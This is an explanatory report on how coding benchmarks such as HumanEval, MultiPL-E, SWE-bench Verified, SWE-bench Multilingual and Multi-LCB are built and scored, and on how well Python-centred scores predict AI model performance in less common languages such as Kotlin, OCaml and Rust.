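# How well coding benchmarks predict AI performance in less common programming languages

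## What coding benchmarks measure and which languages count as less common

Programmers use large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and source code, to write and repair software. Researchers and AI companies compare these models using coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with an automatic way of checking the answers. Most of the tasks are in Python and a few other popular languages. *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (Raihan, Newman and Zampieri, 2026) cites survey evidence that nearly 70% of studies of code-writing models involve Python. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers often read them as a measure of general programming ability, but a team that works in Kotlin, OCaml or COBOL has to guess how far the scores apply to its own code.

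### From a task to a score

Each benchmark task consists of a description for the model and a set of tests that the model normally does not receive. The model writes a program, and evaluation software runs it against the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. A typical test is one line that pairs an input with the output a correct program must return. A program counts as a solution only if it passes every test.

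One task in HumanEval, a Python benchmark from 2021, asks for a function that takes a list of integers and returns the largest negative one and the smallest positive one, with None, Python's empty value, in place of either number if it doesn't exist. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an answer by Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. The program split the list into negatives and positives, replaced an empty group with None, and then took the maximum of the negative group. It worked on a list that contained −2 and several positive numbers, but crashed on lists with no negatives because Python raises an error when a program takes the maximum of None. The answer fails the task under the all-tests rule, although a human reviewer might call it nearly right.

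Older evaluations compared the text of a model's program with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex and HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this method because many different programs can do the same job. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Tests avoid this problem but check only outputs, so a Haskell program can pass all of them and still be code that no experienced Haskell programmer would accept.

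Models produce text by random sampling, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The most common score, pass@1, is the share of tasks that a model's first answer solves. Its general form, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n answers for each task (n must be at least k), count the number c that pass, and calculate

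pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a task and three of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five answers from the ten and 21 ways to pick five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Plugging the success rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ is simpler and gives 0.83, but this method understates the true value on average.

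The number of answers allowed per problem, k, can change a score greatly. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one answer each and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@1 is closer to the situation of a programmer who has no ready-made tests for picking a correct answer out of a hundred.

Small benchmarks also give noisy scores. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 percentage points. For a model that solves about half of them, the score has a standard error of roughly 4 points if the problems are treated as a random sample from a larger pool. A gap of two or three points on a benchmark of that size is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in ability.

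### Functions, issues and whole programs

In each HumanEval task, the model writes a single short function. In an issue-resolution task, the model receives an existing code base and a report of a problem in it, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this type. In other benchmarks, the model writes a whole program from a written specification and decides which files and data structures to use and how to divide the work.

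Single functions are the easiest tasks to compare across languages, because a researcher can pose the same small problem in Python and in Racket. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tests only single functions, partly because using issues from real projects would have required equivalent issues in every language, which are hard to find. When a model resolves fewer issues in one language than in another, the cause may be the language or harder projects. A whole-program specification that doesn't prescribe a language also allows a like-for-like comparison, but such tasks take much longer to write and run.

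Larger tasks also require a harness, the software around a model that lets it read files, run commands and see errors. The harness matters especially for less common languages. A model that gets a detail of OCaml's syntax wrong will fail a test that allows one answer and no feedback, but in a harness it can run the compiler, read the error message and try again. Many current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering; more reasoning takes more time and money. A score therefore measures the combination of model, harness and effort setting, and two published scores for the same model can differ because of the harness or effort setting alone.

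### How much public code each language has

Models learn programming languages mainly from examples, and a large share of the public examples is on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their projects in repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues counted the public repositories for nine languages on 2 July 2025. Their list omits Kotlin and OCaml, but a personal tally posted on GitHub, *Most popular languages on GitHub as of April 06, 2024* (2024), has figures for both. Raihan and colleagues measured something closer to what models train on. They merged seven public collections of code, removed exact duplicates and counted the files in each language.

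| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GitHub repositories, April 2024 | Files in seven merged code collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 9,710,000 | 154,300,000 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 11,150,000 | 56,900,000 |
| Kotlin | – | 1,413,000 | 8,600,000 |
| R | 981,000 | 849,000 | 5,100,000 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 378,000 | 2,350,000 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 144,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Elixir | – | 106,000 | 882,000 |
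| Julia | 81,000 | 69,000 | 447,000 |
| OCaml | – | 33,700 | 364,000 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 20,700 | 198,000 |
| COBOL | – | – | 34,900 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | – | 1,678 |
| MoonBit | 400 | – | – |

In July 2025 there were about 7,400 Python repositories for every one in Gleam, a functional language whose first stable version came out in March 2024. Raihan and colleagues found 646 languages in their merged collection, but twelve of them make up three quarters of it. The 2024 tally deserves some caution because it lists 43 million repositories for JSX, an extension of JavaScript, which is plainly an error. Its total for Python is also less than half the number that Giagnorio and colleagues found fifteen months later. Growth alone is unlikely to explain that difference, so ratios are more reliable when both numbers come from the same column.

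Researchers call Python and Java high-resource languages because models can train on a very large amount of public code in them. Low-resource languages, such as OCaml and Racket, have much less. The terms describe how much code is available, not how many people use the language. Kotlin, for example, is widely used but has about an eighth as many repositories as Java in the 2024 tally. Márton Braun, an engineer at Google, wrote in 2023 that more than 95% of the top 1,000 Android apps use Kotlin and that it is the main language of over half of professional Android developers, compared with a quarter for Java. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm that ranks languages by their presence on GitHub and the question site Stack Overflow, put Kotlin in joint 14th place in April 2026. Several languages that researchers class as low-resource also have many users. Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in a survey of research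 on how models write code in such languages, cite estimates of 3.5 million developers for Rust and 4.5 million for Swift.

There is no agreed definition of a low-resource programming language. Giagnorio and colleagues follow earlier studies in treating Haskell, Lua and R as low-resource. Raihan and colleagues use four tiers and place those three in the medium tier, along with Kotlin. They put OCaml, Elixir, Julia and Racket in the low tier and COBOL and Gleam in the lowest, which they call scarce. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a multi-language benchmark, even lists TypeScript as low-resource, based on the TIOBE index, a popularity ranking that uses web searches. Yet TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025, ahead of Python and JavaScript, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. A study's average for "low-resource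 languages" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which languages it includes.

Even a good count of repositories only approximates how much code in each language a given model was trained on. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on an open code model, breaks down the training data by language: 60.4 gigabytes of Python, 1.03 of OCaml, 0.30 of R and 0.03 of Racket. R has about 25 times as many repositories as OCaml in the 2024 tally, yet this model was trained on less than a third as much R as OCaml. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish such breakdowns, so for those models the amount of public code has to serve as an estimate.

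Whether a language counts as less common also depends on when a model was trained, especially if the language is new. A no-resource language is one with almost no code in a given model's training data. Giagnorio and colleagues chose Gleam and MoonBit, a language for cloud computing, as their examples. GitHub had 560 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit repositories before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models they tested. The training data of newer models may include much more code in both, so a language can be no-resource for one model but not for a newer one.

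### How Python became the default, and the first wide test beyond it

The habit of testing in Python goes back to two benchmarks from 2021. OpenAI trained the original Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub and built HumanEval to test it. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems has a function name and arguments, a short description and an average of 7.7 tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP. Google crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. Unlike HumanEval's prompts, the original MBPP prompt includes the tests used to score the model's answer.

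Cassano and colleagues wrote that evaluation stayed with Python at the time because machine learning researchers knew the language and had already put painstaking work into benchmarks for it, and because it was the best-represented language in training data. Neither reason implies that a Python score measures programming ability in general.

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to limit contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling solutions. They noted that GitHub already held more than ten repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site whose problems made up part of another benchmark. Writing new problems helps only for a while, since solutions spread once a benchmark is public. Researchers who control the training data can search it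 for overlaps, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model. Giagnorio and colleagues, for instance, looked for matching runs of eight consecutive words or symbols before they trained models on Gleam and MoonBit.

Contamination can distort comparisons between languages, because benchmarks that began in Python have had the most time to leak in Python. If a model has seen the Python solutions but no Racket ones, its Python score is too high, and the drop-off (the difference in percentage points between Python and the other language on the same problems) overstates the real gap in ability.

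MultiPL-E, which Cassano and colleagues published in 2022, was the first large attempt to measure that difference. It is a parallel benchmark, which means it sets the same problems in every language it covers. Cassano and colleagues wrote 18 small translators, each about 200 lines long, to convert HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages. Each translator converts the function's name and arguments, the tests, any type declarations and the wording of the description, so that a Python "list" becomes a "vector" in the Rust version. It doesn't need to translate the solution, because the model has to write that. For MBPP, they also removed the tests from the prompt and kept them hidden.

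MultiPL-E tested three models of the time, Codex, CodeGen and InCoder, with 200 answers per problem. On HumanEval, Codex scored 45.9% in Python and showed no reliable difference from that score in C++, JavaScript, Scala or TypeScript. Its JavaScript score was 2.3 points higher, a gap well within chance. Lua, with only 0.2% of activity on GitHub, was its ninth-best language. The paper took the good results in the new translations as a sign that contamination had not inflated the Python score much. That inference is weakened by the possibility that a model that remembers a Python solution can carry it over into JavaScript.

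Codex's match with Python was also narrower than the headline finding suggests. Of the four languages where it matched, all but Scala were in the paper's high-frequency class, and Codex did reliably worse in the less frequent classes as a group. The match also disappeared on the MBPP problems, where Codex's scores differed reliably from Python in all 18 languages, even though the same people tested the same model in the same year. All three models are long out of date, and their scores have no bearing on the models of December 2026.

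The problem that MultiPL-E raised is still open. Scores may fall by about the same amount for every model in less common languages, in which case the best model in Python would still be the best in OCaml, and a buyer could still use the Python ranking. Or some models' scores may fall much further than others', in which case a buyer who relied on the Python ranking could choose the wrong model. Researchers who study tests use the term predictive validity for how well a score on one test forecasts performance on another task. For coding benchmarks, the question is whether scores based mostly on popular languages forecast performance in less common ones.

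## SWE-bench and its multi-language versions: which languages the headline scores cover

From late 2024 until early 2026, AI companies usually announced a new model with its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve resolving software issues, all in Python. They have since moved on to other tests, some of which cover as many as nine languages, but nearly all of those languages are popular.

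### How SWE-bench Verified works

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They collected problems reported on GitHub that the projects' developers had already fixed, so each task came with a known solution and a set of tests. The SWE-bench website lists 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. The model works on the code from before the fix. Some tests fail on that code and pass once the problem is fixed. The others pass before and after the fix, and detect changes that break something else.

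Some of these tasks were unfair because tests rejected correct fixes, descriptions left out requirements, and a few tests failed for reasons unrelated to the fix, such as the operating system. To fix this, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the tasks in 2024, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Most of the 500 are small jobs. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from an independent testing company, groups them by estimated working time: 194 take less than 15 minutes, 261 take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 take longer.

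SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding score in model releases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. Many of those leads were smaller than the difference that switching harnesses can make. Vals AI measured 82.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line, and 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex harness.

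OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function, get_annotation, that is not named in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix, including exact line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

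The flawed tasks make the highest scores hard to interpret. The audit's 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, which OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, or 15 failures in 500, so the model passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the published fixes. Remembering those fixes would not help it with a company's private code, in Python or any other language.

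### What the laboratories report now

Anthropic kept Verified for longer than OpenAI did. A table R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' documents lists a Verified score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and none for GPT-5.5. By September Anthropic had dropped it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical document released with the model, gives scores for three other members of the SWE-bench family: Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal, which adds images such as screenshots to the problem reports. Vals AI no longer runs Verified on new models because scores have reached the ceiling.

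OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as the replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Anthropic still reported a Pro score in September, 81.2% for Fable 5.1.

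In November 2026, the main table on the product page for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had no score from any version of SWE-bench. Its two coding benchmarks were FrontierCode 2.0, on which the model scored 49.1%, and FrontierSWE v2, on which it scored 69.9%. Anthropic's September system card describes earlier or current versions of both. FrontierCode, by the company Cognition, had 150 tasks based on changes to open-source projects, and its graders assess code quality as well as test results. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 very long tasks, some of which take a model close to 20 hours.

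One of the 34 FrontierSWE tasks is to port Quantum Espresso, a physics program, from Fortran to Rust. Older, less common languages like Fortran rarely appear in headline benchmarks, and here the model only has to read Fortran, since it writes the new code in Rust. The task accounts for about 3% of the score.

### SWE-bench Multilingual

SWE-bench Multilingual, which Kabir Khandpur developed with the SWE-bench team in 2025, covers the most languages of any benchmark in the family. It has 300 tasks from 42 repositories and uses the same format as the original. The SWE-bench team counts 30 tasks in C, 12 in C++, 42 in Go, 43 in Java, 43 in JavaScript or TypeScript, 43 in PHP, 44 in Ruby and 43 in Rust. None are in Kotlin, OCaml, Haskell, Elixir, Fortran or COBOL.

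Less common languages had little chance of being included in the benchmark. Khandpur chose nine popular languages using the annual Stack Overflow developer survey, then looked for projects among the 100 most-starred repositories in each. A project also had to have many candidate issues, use English as its main human language, and contain code that he could build and test on his own machine in a reasonable time. About 30% of the repositories failed that last requirement. These rules make sense for a benchmark that other people have to run, but they favor languages with many large, active public projects.

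The selection is narrow within some languages too. Eleven of the twelve C++ tasks come from fmt, a text-formatting library, so the C++ score mostly measures performance on that library. The PHP tasks come from four repositories. Most fixes are also short, with the median reference solution changing ten lines.

Khandpur tested one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, in a harness called SWE-agent with a spending limit of $2.50. It solved 43% of the Multilingual tasks, compared with 63% on Verified. The 20-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of language as a parallel benchmark would, because the Multilingual tasks are different and may be harder. Contamination could also have raised the Python score. There is little sign that the model was recalling old fixes on the Multilingual tasks. A model that relied on memory should do better on older issues, but this one solved 42%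 of the issues from 2021 or earlier and 44% of the sixteen from 2025.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's September system card gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5, 89.1% for Fable 5.1 and 89.5% for Claude Opus 5, each averaged over five runs at the highest effort setting. *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page on the score-tracking site LLM Reference, lists Fable 5.2 highest at 96.6% and attributes that score to the November 2026 system card. The page also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash at 81.0% and two IBM models at 41.9% and 30.8%. The developers reported all of these scores themselves, and their harnesses differ.

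The gap with Python has also narrowed. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Verified in Vals AI's test and 89.5% on Multilingual in Anthropic's, a difference of 7.5 points. Part of the narrowing is inevitable, because a score of 97% on Verified has little room to rise, while Multilingual scores can still improve.

### Multi-SWE-bench and the effect of the tasks

Multi-SWE-bench, which appeared in April 2025, is a separate benchmark from SWE-bench Multilingual. It has 1,632 issues in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, which 68 expert annotators checked by hand (*Multi-SWE-bench*, 2025). A later version, presented at the NeurIPS conference, adds Python and has 2,132 tasks (*Multi-SWE-bench*). The specialist site LLM Stats mixes up the two benchmarks. Its *SWE-bench Multilingual* page gives the task count, languages and annotators of Multi-SWE-bench, next to a leaderboard on which Claude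 Opus 4.6 has 77.8%. On its *Multi-SWE-Bench* page, the best score in May 2026 was 52.7%, from MiniMax M2.7. A buyer who confused the two could think a model was worse when it had taken a harder test.

*Multi-SWE-bench* tested nine models that were current in early 2025, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in three harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has results by language on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table uses its OpenHands results for Multi-SWE-bench and Khandpur's results for SWE-bench Multilingual.

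| Language | Tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved | Tasks in Multi-SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 58% | 239 | 16% |
| Java | 43 | 53% | 128 | 22% |
| PHP | 43 | 49% | – | – |
| Ruby | 44 | 43% | – | – |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 35% | 580 | 4% |
| C++ | 12 | 33% | 129 | 15% |
| Go | 42 | 31% | 428 | 7% |
| C | 30 | 27% | 128 | 9% |

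In Python, the same model and harness solved 52% of the tasks in Verified. The low scores in the right-hand column don't by themselves show that a strong model of early 2025 was close to useless outside Python, because the same model scored far higher in the same languages on the other benchmark. It solved 58% of the Rust tasks there, compared with 16% in the right-hand column, and its score for JavaScript and TypeScript was almost nine times as high. The harnesses differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of projects and issues, since a "Rust" score on an issue-resolution benchmark covers only particular bugs in a handful of Rust projects.

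Scores vary just as much between projects in the same language. In Khandpur's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all five tasks from Nushell, a command-line shell written in Rust, but only two of seven from Ruff, a Rust program that checks Python code. In Go, it solved three of five tasks from Terraform and two of fourteen from Caddy, a web server.

On both benchmarks, scores are higher for Rust and Java than for JavaScript and TypeScript, even though the latter two are among the three most-used languages on GitHub. The amount of public code therefore doesn't determine the order by itself. Khandpur considered whether the Rust tasks were easier and found that their solutions changed more lines on average than those in other languages, but line count is only a rough guide to difficulty.

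Other multi-language versions do not cover the missing languages. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) has 2,110 tasks from 21 repositories, but only in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. Kotlin appears in two issue-resolution tests outside the SWE-bench family, SWE-Compass and JetBrains's Kotlin Benchmark.

### The arithmetic of a pooled score

Even when a benchmark includes a language, its headline score may hide a failure there. The headline on a test such as SWE-bench Multilingual is a pooled score, which means that it counts all solved tasks together regardless of language. This is the same as an average of the language scores, weighted by the number of tasks:

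headline = (n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂ + …) / N

where n₁ is the number of tasks in the first language, s₁ is the model's score in that language, and N is the total number of tasks. A change in one language moves the headline by that change multiplied by the language's share of the tasks.

Suppose 12 of the 300 tasks were in OCaml, and a model scored 40% on those and 95% on the rest. Because OCaml would make up only 4% of the tasks, the headline score would fall just 2.2 points, from 95% to 92.8%. The model would be a poor choice for an OCaml team, but it would look only slightly weaker than its rivals, and might not look any weaker, since a score of 95% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The benchmark actually has no OCaml tasks, so poor performance in OCaml wouldn't lower the headline score at all.

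Claude Fable 5.2's published score of 96.6% means that it fails about ten of the 300 tasks in an average run. Those failures could be spread evenly over the languages, but the pooled score alone doesn't rule out the very unlikely case that they are all in C++. The model would then solve only two of the twelve C++ tasks and still have the highest score on the list. Anthropic's September system card gives no scores by language for this benchmark.

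Publishing a score for each language would help, but some of the scores would be too noisy to use. There are only twelve C++ tasks, so each is worth 8.3 points of the C++ score. A model that solves eleven scores 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 99%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the tasks are independent, and eleven of the twelve come from the same library. Java's score would be less noisy because it has 43 tasks, each worth 2.3 points. An OCaml team would therefore learn very little from a benchmark with only a dozen OCaml tasks, even if it reported the OCaml score separately.

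### Do laboratories train for the languages they report?

The scores may also indirectly affect how well models handle the languages they leave out. A high score on a well-known benchmark brings an AI company customers and publicity, so the company has a reason to use its limited training time and computing power on the languages in that benchmark rather than on an untested language such as OCaml. If companies respond to that incentive, benchmark scores will overstate how good models are in other languages, and the error may grow as companies get better at training for the tests.

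*Multi-SWE-bench* also released Multi-SWE-RL, a set of 4,723 training tasks in the same seven languages, built with the same process as the benchmark. The SWE-bench team offers SWE-smith, a tool for training software engineering agents, and in a post Khandpur asks researchers who use SWE-bench Multilingual to cite the SWE-smith paper. Training a model with either resource gives it practice in the format of the test and, with Multi-SWE-RL, in the languages of the test.

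There is similar evidence for harnesses. Khandpur wrote that existing harnesses often relied on Python-specific tools and were in effect overfitted to Verified. He quoted the SWE-bench Multimodal paper, which found that three of the systems it studied, Agentless, Moatless and AutoCodeRover, began every task by parsing the code to find the likely location of the bug. Many open-source harnesses had hard-coded Python support. A team using such a harness on a Haskell project would have had trouble before the model wrote any code.

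The claim about the leading laboratories is an inference. A public training set doesn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used it, and these companies do not publish the mix of languages in their training data. The contamination that OpenAI found doesn't prove intent either, because any large collection of public code includes fixes from popular Python projects. A simpler explanation for a focus on popular languages is that they have the most customers and the most projects with working tests. Benchmark authors choose them for much the same reasons, so companies might train on the same languages even if nobody published a score.

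A stronger objection is that skill transfers between languages. To fix a bug, a model has to interpret the report, find the right file, identify the cause and check that nothing else broke, and little of this depends on syntax. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are some evidence of transfer. When Anthropic released the model, the standard issue-resolution score covered only Python, yet it solved 58% of Khandpur's Rust tasks and 53% of the Java ones. Those results should have been much worse if training for the benchmark had helped only in Python. Tests that set the same contest problems in Python and other languages measure transfer more directly.

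The rise in SWE-bench Multilingual scores since 2025 is consistent with two explanations. Models may have become better at programming in general, which raised scores in all nine languages, or companies may have trained harder on those languages once they began to report the score. Only results in languages outside the published tests can distinguish the two. General improvement should also raise scores in languages such as OCaml and Elixir, while training aimed at the benchmark would make those scores lag behind the nine. The cleanest comparison would be between two languages with similar amounts of public code, only one of which appears in the published tests.

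## Multi-LCB: the same contest problems in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same contest problems in Python and eleven other languages, including Kotlin, to separate the effect of a language from the effect of the projects chosen to represent it. Several models that scored almost the same in Python differed by as much as 49 points in Kotlin.

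### How the conversion works

The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that collects new problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem has a release date, so testers can limit a test to problems released after a model's training data ends, which makes contamination less likely. LiveCodeBench has become a standard test for new models. The version that Ivanova and colleagues converted has 1,055 problems.

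AtCoder and Codeforces problems already suit any programming language because a solution only has to read plain text from standard input and print its answer to standard output. For example, one problem asks how many positive integers up to N have exactly nine divisors. Given the input "200", a correct program prints "3", and the same test works whether the program is written in Python, Kotlin or Scala.

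LeetCode problems need converting because the solver completes a Python function, which the site calls with Python values. Ivanova and colleagues wrote a converter that turns those values into lines of text. In one problem, the list [3, 2, 2] and the number 2 become "3 2 2" on one line and "2" on the next. For a table of numbers, the first line gives the number of rows. The converter handles the examples in the problem description and the hidden tests in the same way.

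The model then receives the description with an instruction to act as an expert programmer in the target language. Only the name of the language changes between versions. The evaluation software checks the program's printed output and, as in the earlier benchmarks, counts a solution as correct only if it passes every test. Each test has a limit of six seconds and four gigabytes of memory.

This design is simpler than MultiPL-E's, which needed a separate translator for every language. As in any parallel benchmark, a lower score in Kotlin than in Python can't be due to harder problems. LiveCodeBench had already left out problems with several valid answers, and Ivanova and colleagues checked about 500 problems by hand and found none that depended on features of a particular language.

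The comparison between languages is still not perfectly fair, because reading and splitting lines of text takes more code in Java or Go than in Python, which creates more chances for error. The new setup may also have lowered Python scores slightly. Ivanova and colleagues compared 17 of their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores for the same models and problem dates, and 16 of theirs were lower, by up to 8.6 points. Natural variation between leaderboards should produce about as many higher scores as lower ones, though they give it as the explanation. Part of the cause may be the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 46.3% in Python at the main setting of 0.2 and 50.5% at 0.6.

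### Average scores by language

The main results cover problems from February to May 2025, and the scores are consistent with a set of 131 problems. Ivanova and colleagues ran each model ten times in each language and averaged the pass@1 scores. They count 24 models, all with publicly available weights, but two of the 24 are OpenAI's GPT-OSS models counted again at a second effort setting.

On average, the models solved 48% of the problems in Python and about 44% in Java and C++. They solved between 33% and 39% in C#, Ruby, PHP, Go, Rust, Kotlin, JavaScript and TypeScript, and just under 29% in Scala, the lowest of the twelve. Scores follow the amount of public code only loosely, since JavaScript and TypeScript scored in the same range as Kotlin, which has far fewer repositories.

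Models vary widely around these averages. The mean drop from Python to Kotlin is 10.2 points, but the median is 3.5, because half of the models lost three points or less and a few lost more than 30. Subtracting ten points from every Python score would therefore give a Kotlin estimate that is too low for most of the models and much too high for those with the largest drops.

The five models with the highest averages all scored one to two points higher in C++ than in Python. These leads are small enough to be due to chance, but a C++ advantage is plausible because C++ is the usual language of programming contests, and contest sites hold many solutions written in it.

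### Six models with high Python scores

The table shows the six models that did best in Python. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | Python | C++ | Kotlin | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 67.7% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
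| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 17.3% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 64.0% | 65.7% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (medium effort) | 63.6% | 65.7% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 43.1% |

The bottom four are within three points of each other in Python, so a team choosing by Python score would treat them as equals. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS-20B scored almost as high in Kotlin as in Python, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 13 points lower. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 47 points lower in Kotlin, where it solved barely a quarter as many problems as DeepSeek-R1-0528, and it solved almost none in Rust.

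Of the top two models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking leads GPT-OSS-120B by 2.9 points in Python but trails it by 3.3 in Kotlin and 22.8 in Rust. The Kotlin difference is small for a test of 131 problems, although GPT-OSS-120B also led in Kotlin at the two other temperatures that Ivanova and colleagues tried. The Rust difference is far too large to be chance. A Rust team that chose between the two by their Python scores would pick Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which fails more than half of the Rust problems, while GPT-OSS-120B fails fewer than a third.

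### Rank correlation and close rivals

Even with these reversals, Python scores carry a good deal of information about Kotlin. Rank correlation measures how much. It compares the order of the models on two tests, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The usual formula, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is 4th in Python and 21st in Kotlin, so its d is 17 and it adds 289 to the sum. Over all 24 rows of the results the sum is 739.5, which gives a correlation of 0.68.

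Two NVIDIA models account for nearly two thirds of that sum. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.90. Python scores therefore predict Kotlin scores well for most of the models but very badly for a couple, and the Python scores don't show which ones.

For the ten best models in Python, the correlation is also 0.68. For the ten with the best average over all twelve languages, it is 0.88, but this selection is circular because it leaves out models that do badly outside Python. A buyer with only Python scores can't exclude those models.

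Scores in the other languages in the test are better predictors. Across the same 24 rows, the rank correlation with Kotlin is 0.92 for Java and 0.98 for Rust. Java's correlation might be high because Kotlin runs on the same underlying platform and can use Java libraries, but Rust is a very different language. Rust and Kotlin scores are alike in that neither can come from specializing in Python. Some of the agreement may also come from the shared test format, so the correlations could be lower on other kinds of work.

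A high correlation across all models can still leave a buyer unable to choose between the best few. Suppose that each model's Kotlin score is its Python score minus a drop-off, and that the size of the drop-off is unrelated to the Python score. The ordinary correlation between the two scores is then

r = s / √(s² + t²)

where s is the standard deviation of the Python scores (how widely they are spread) and t is that of the drop-offs. If Python scores have a spread of 20 points and drop-offs a spread of 10, the correlation is 0.89. Now take only models whose Python scores have a spread of 2 points. The drop-offs vary as much as before, and the correlation falls to 0.20. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The test hasn't become any worse, but the Python differences between the remaining models are too small to outweigh the differences in drop-off.

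The middle of the Multi-LCB results shows this effect even without the NVIDIA models. Seven models scored between 36% and 47% in Python, but their Kotlin scores range from 11.5% to 46.3%, and the rank correlation between the two languages is only 0.18. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a Python lead of a few points clearly did little to predict which of them would do better in Kotlin. Buyers usually face this kind of choice, because they compare a few leading models after ruling out the weak ones.

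### Training that favors Python

The models with the largest drop-offs had been trained further on worked solutions, mostly in Python. NVIDIA started from Qwen2.5 models and trained them to reproduce long chains of reasoning that ended in a program. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), the paper on the first of these training sets, reports that these models beat DeepSeek's comparable ones on LiveCodeBench and one other contest benchmark. Because LiveCodeBench covers only Python, its scores couldn't have revealed any loss in Kotlin or Rust.

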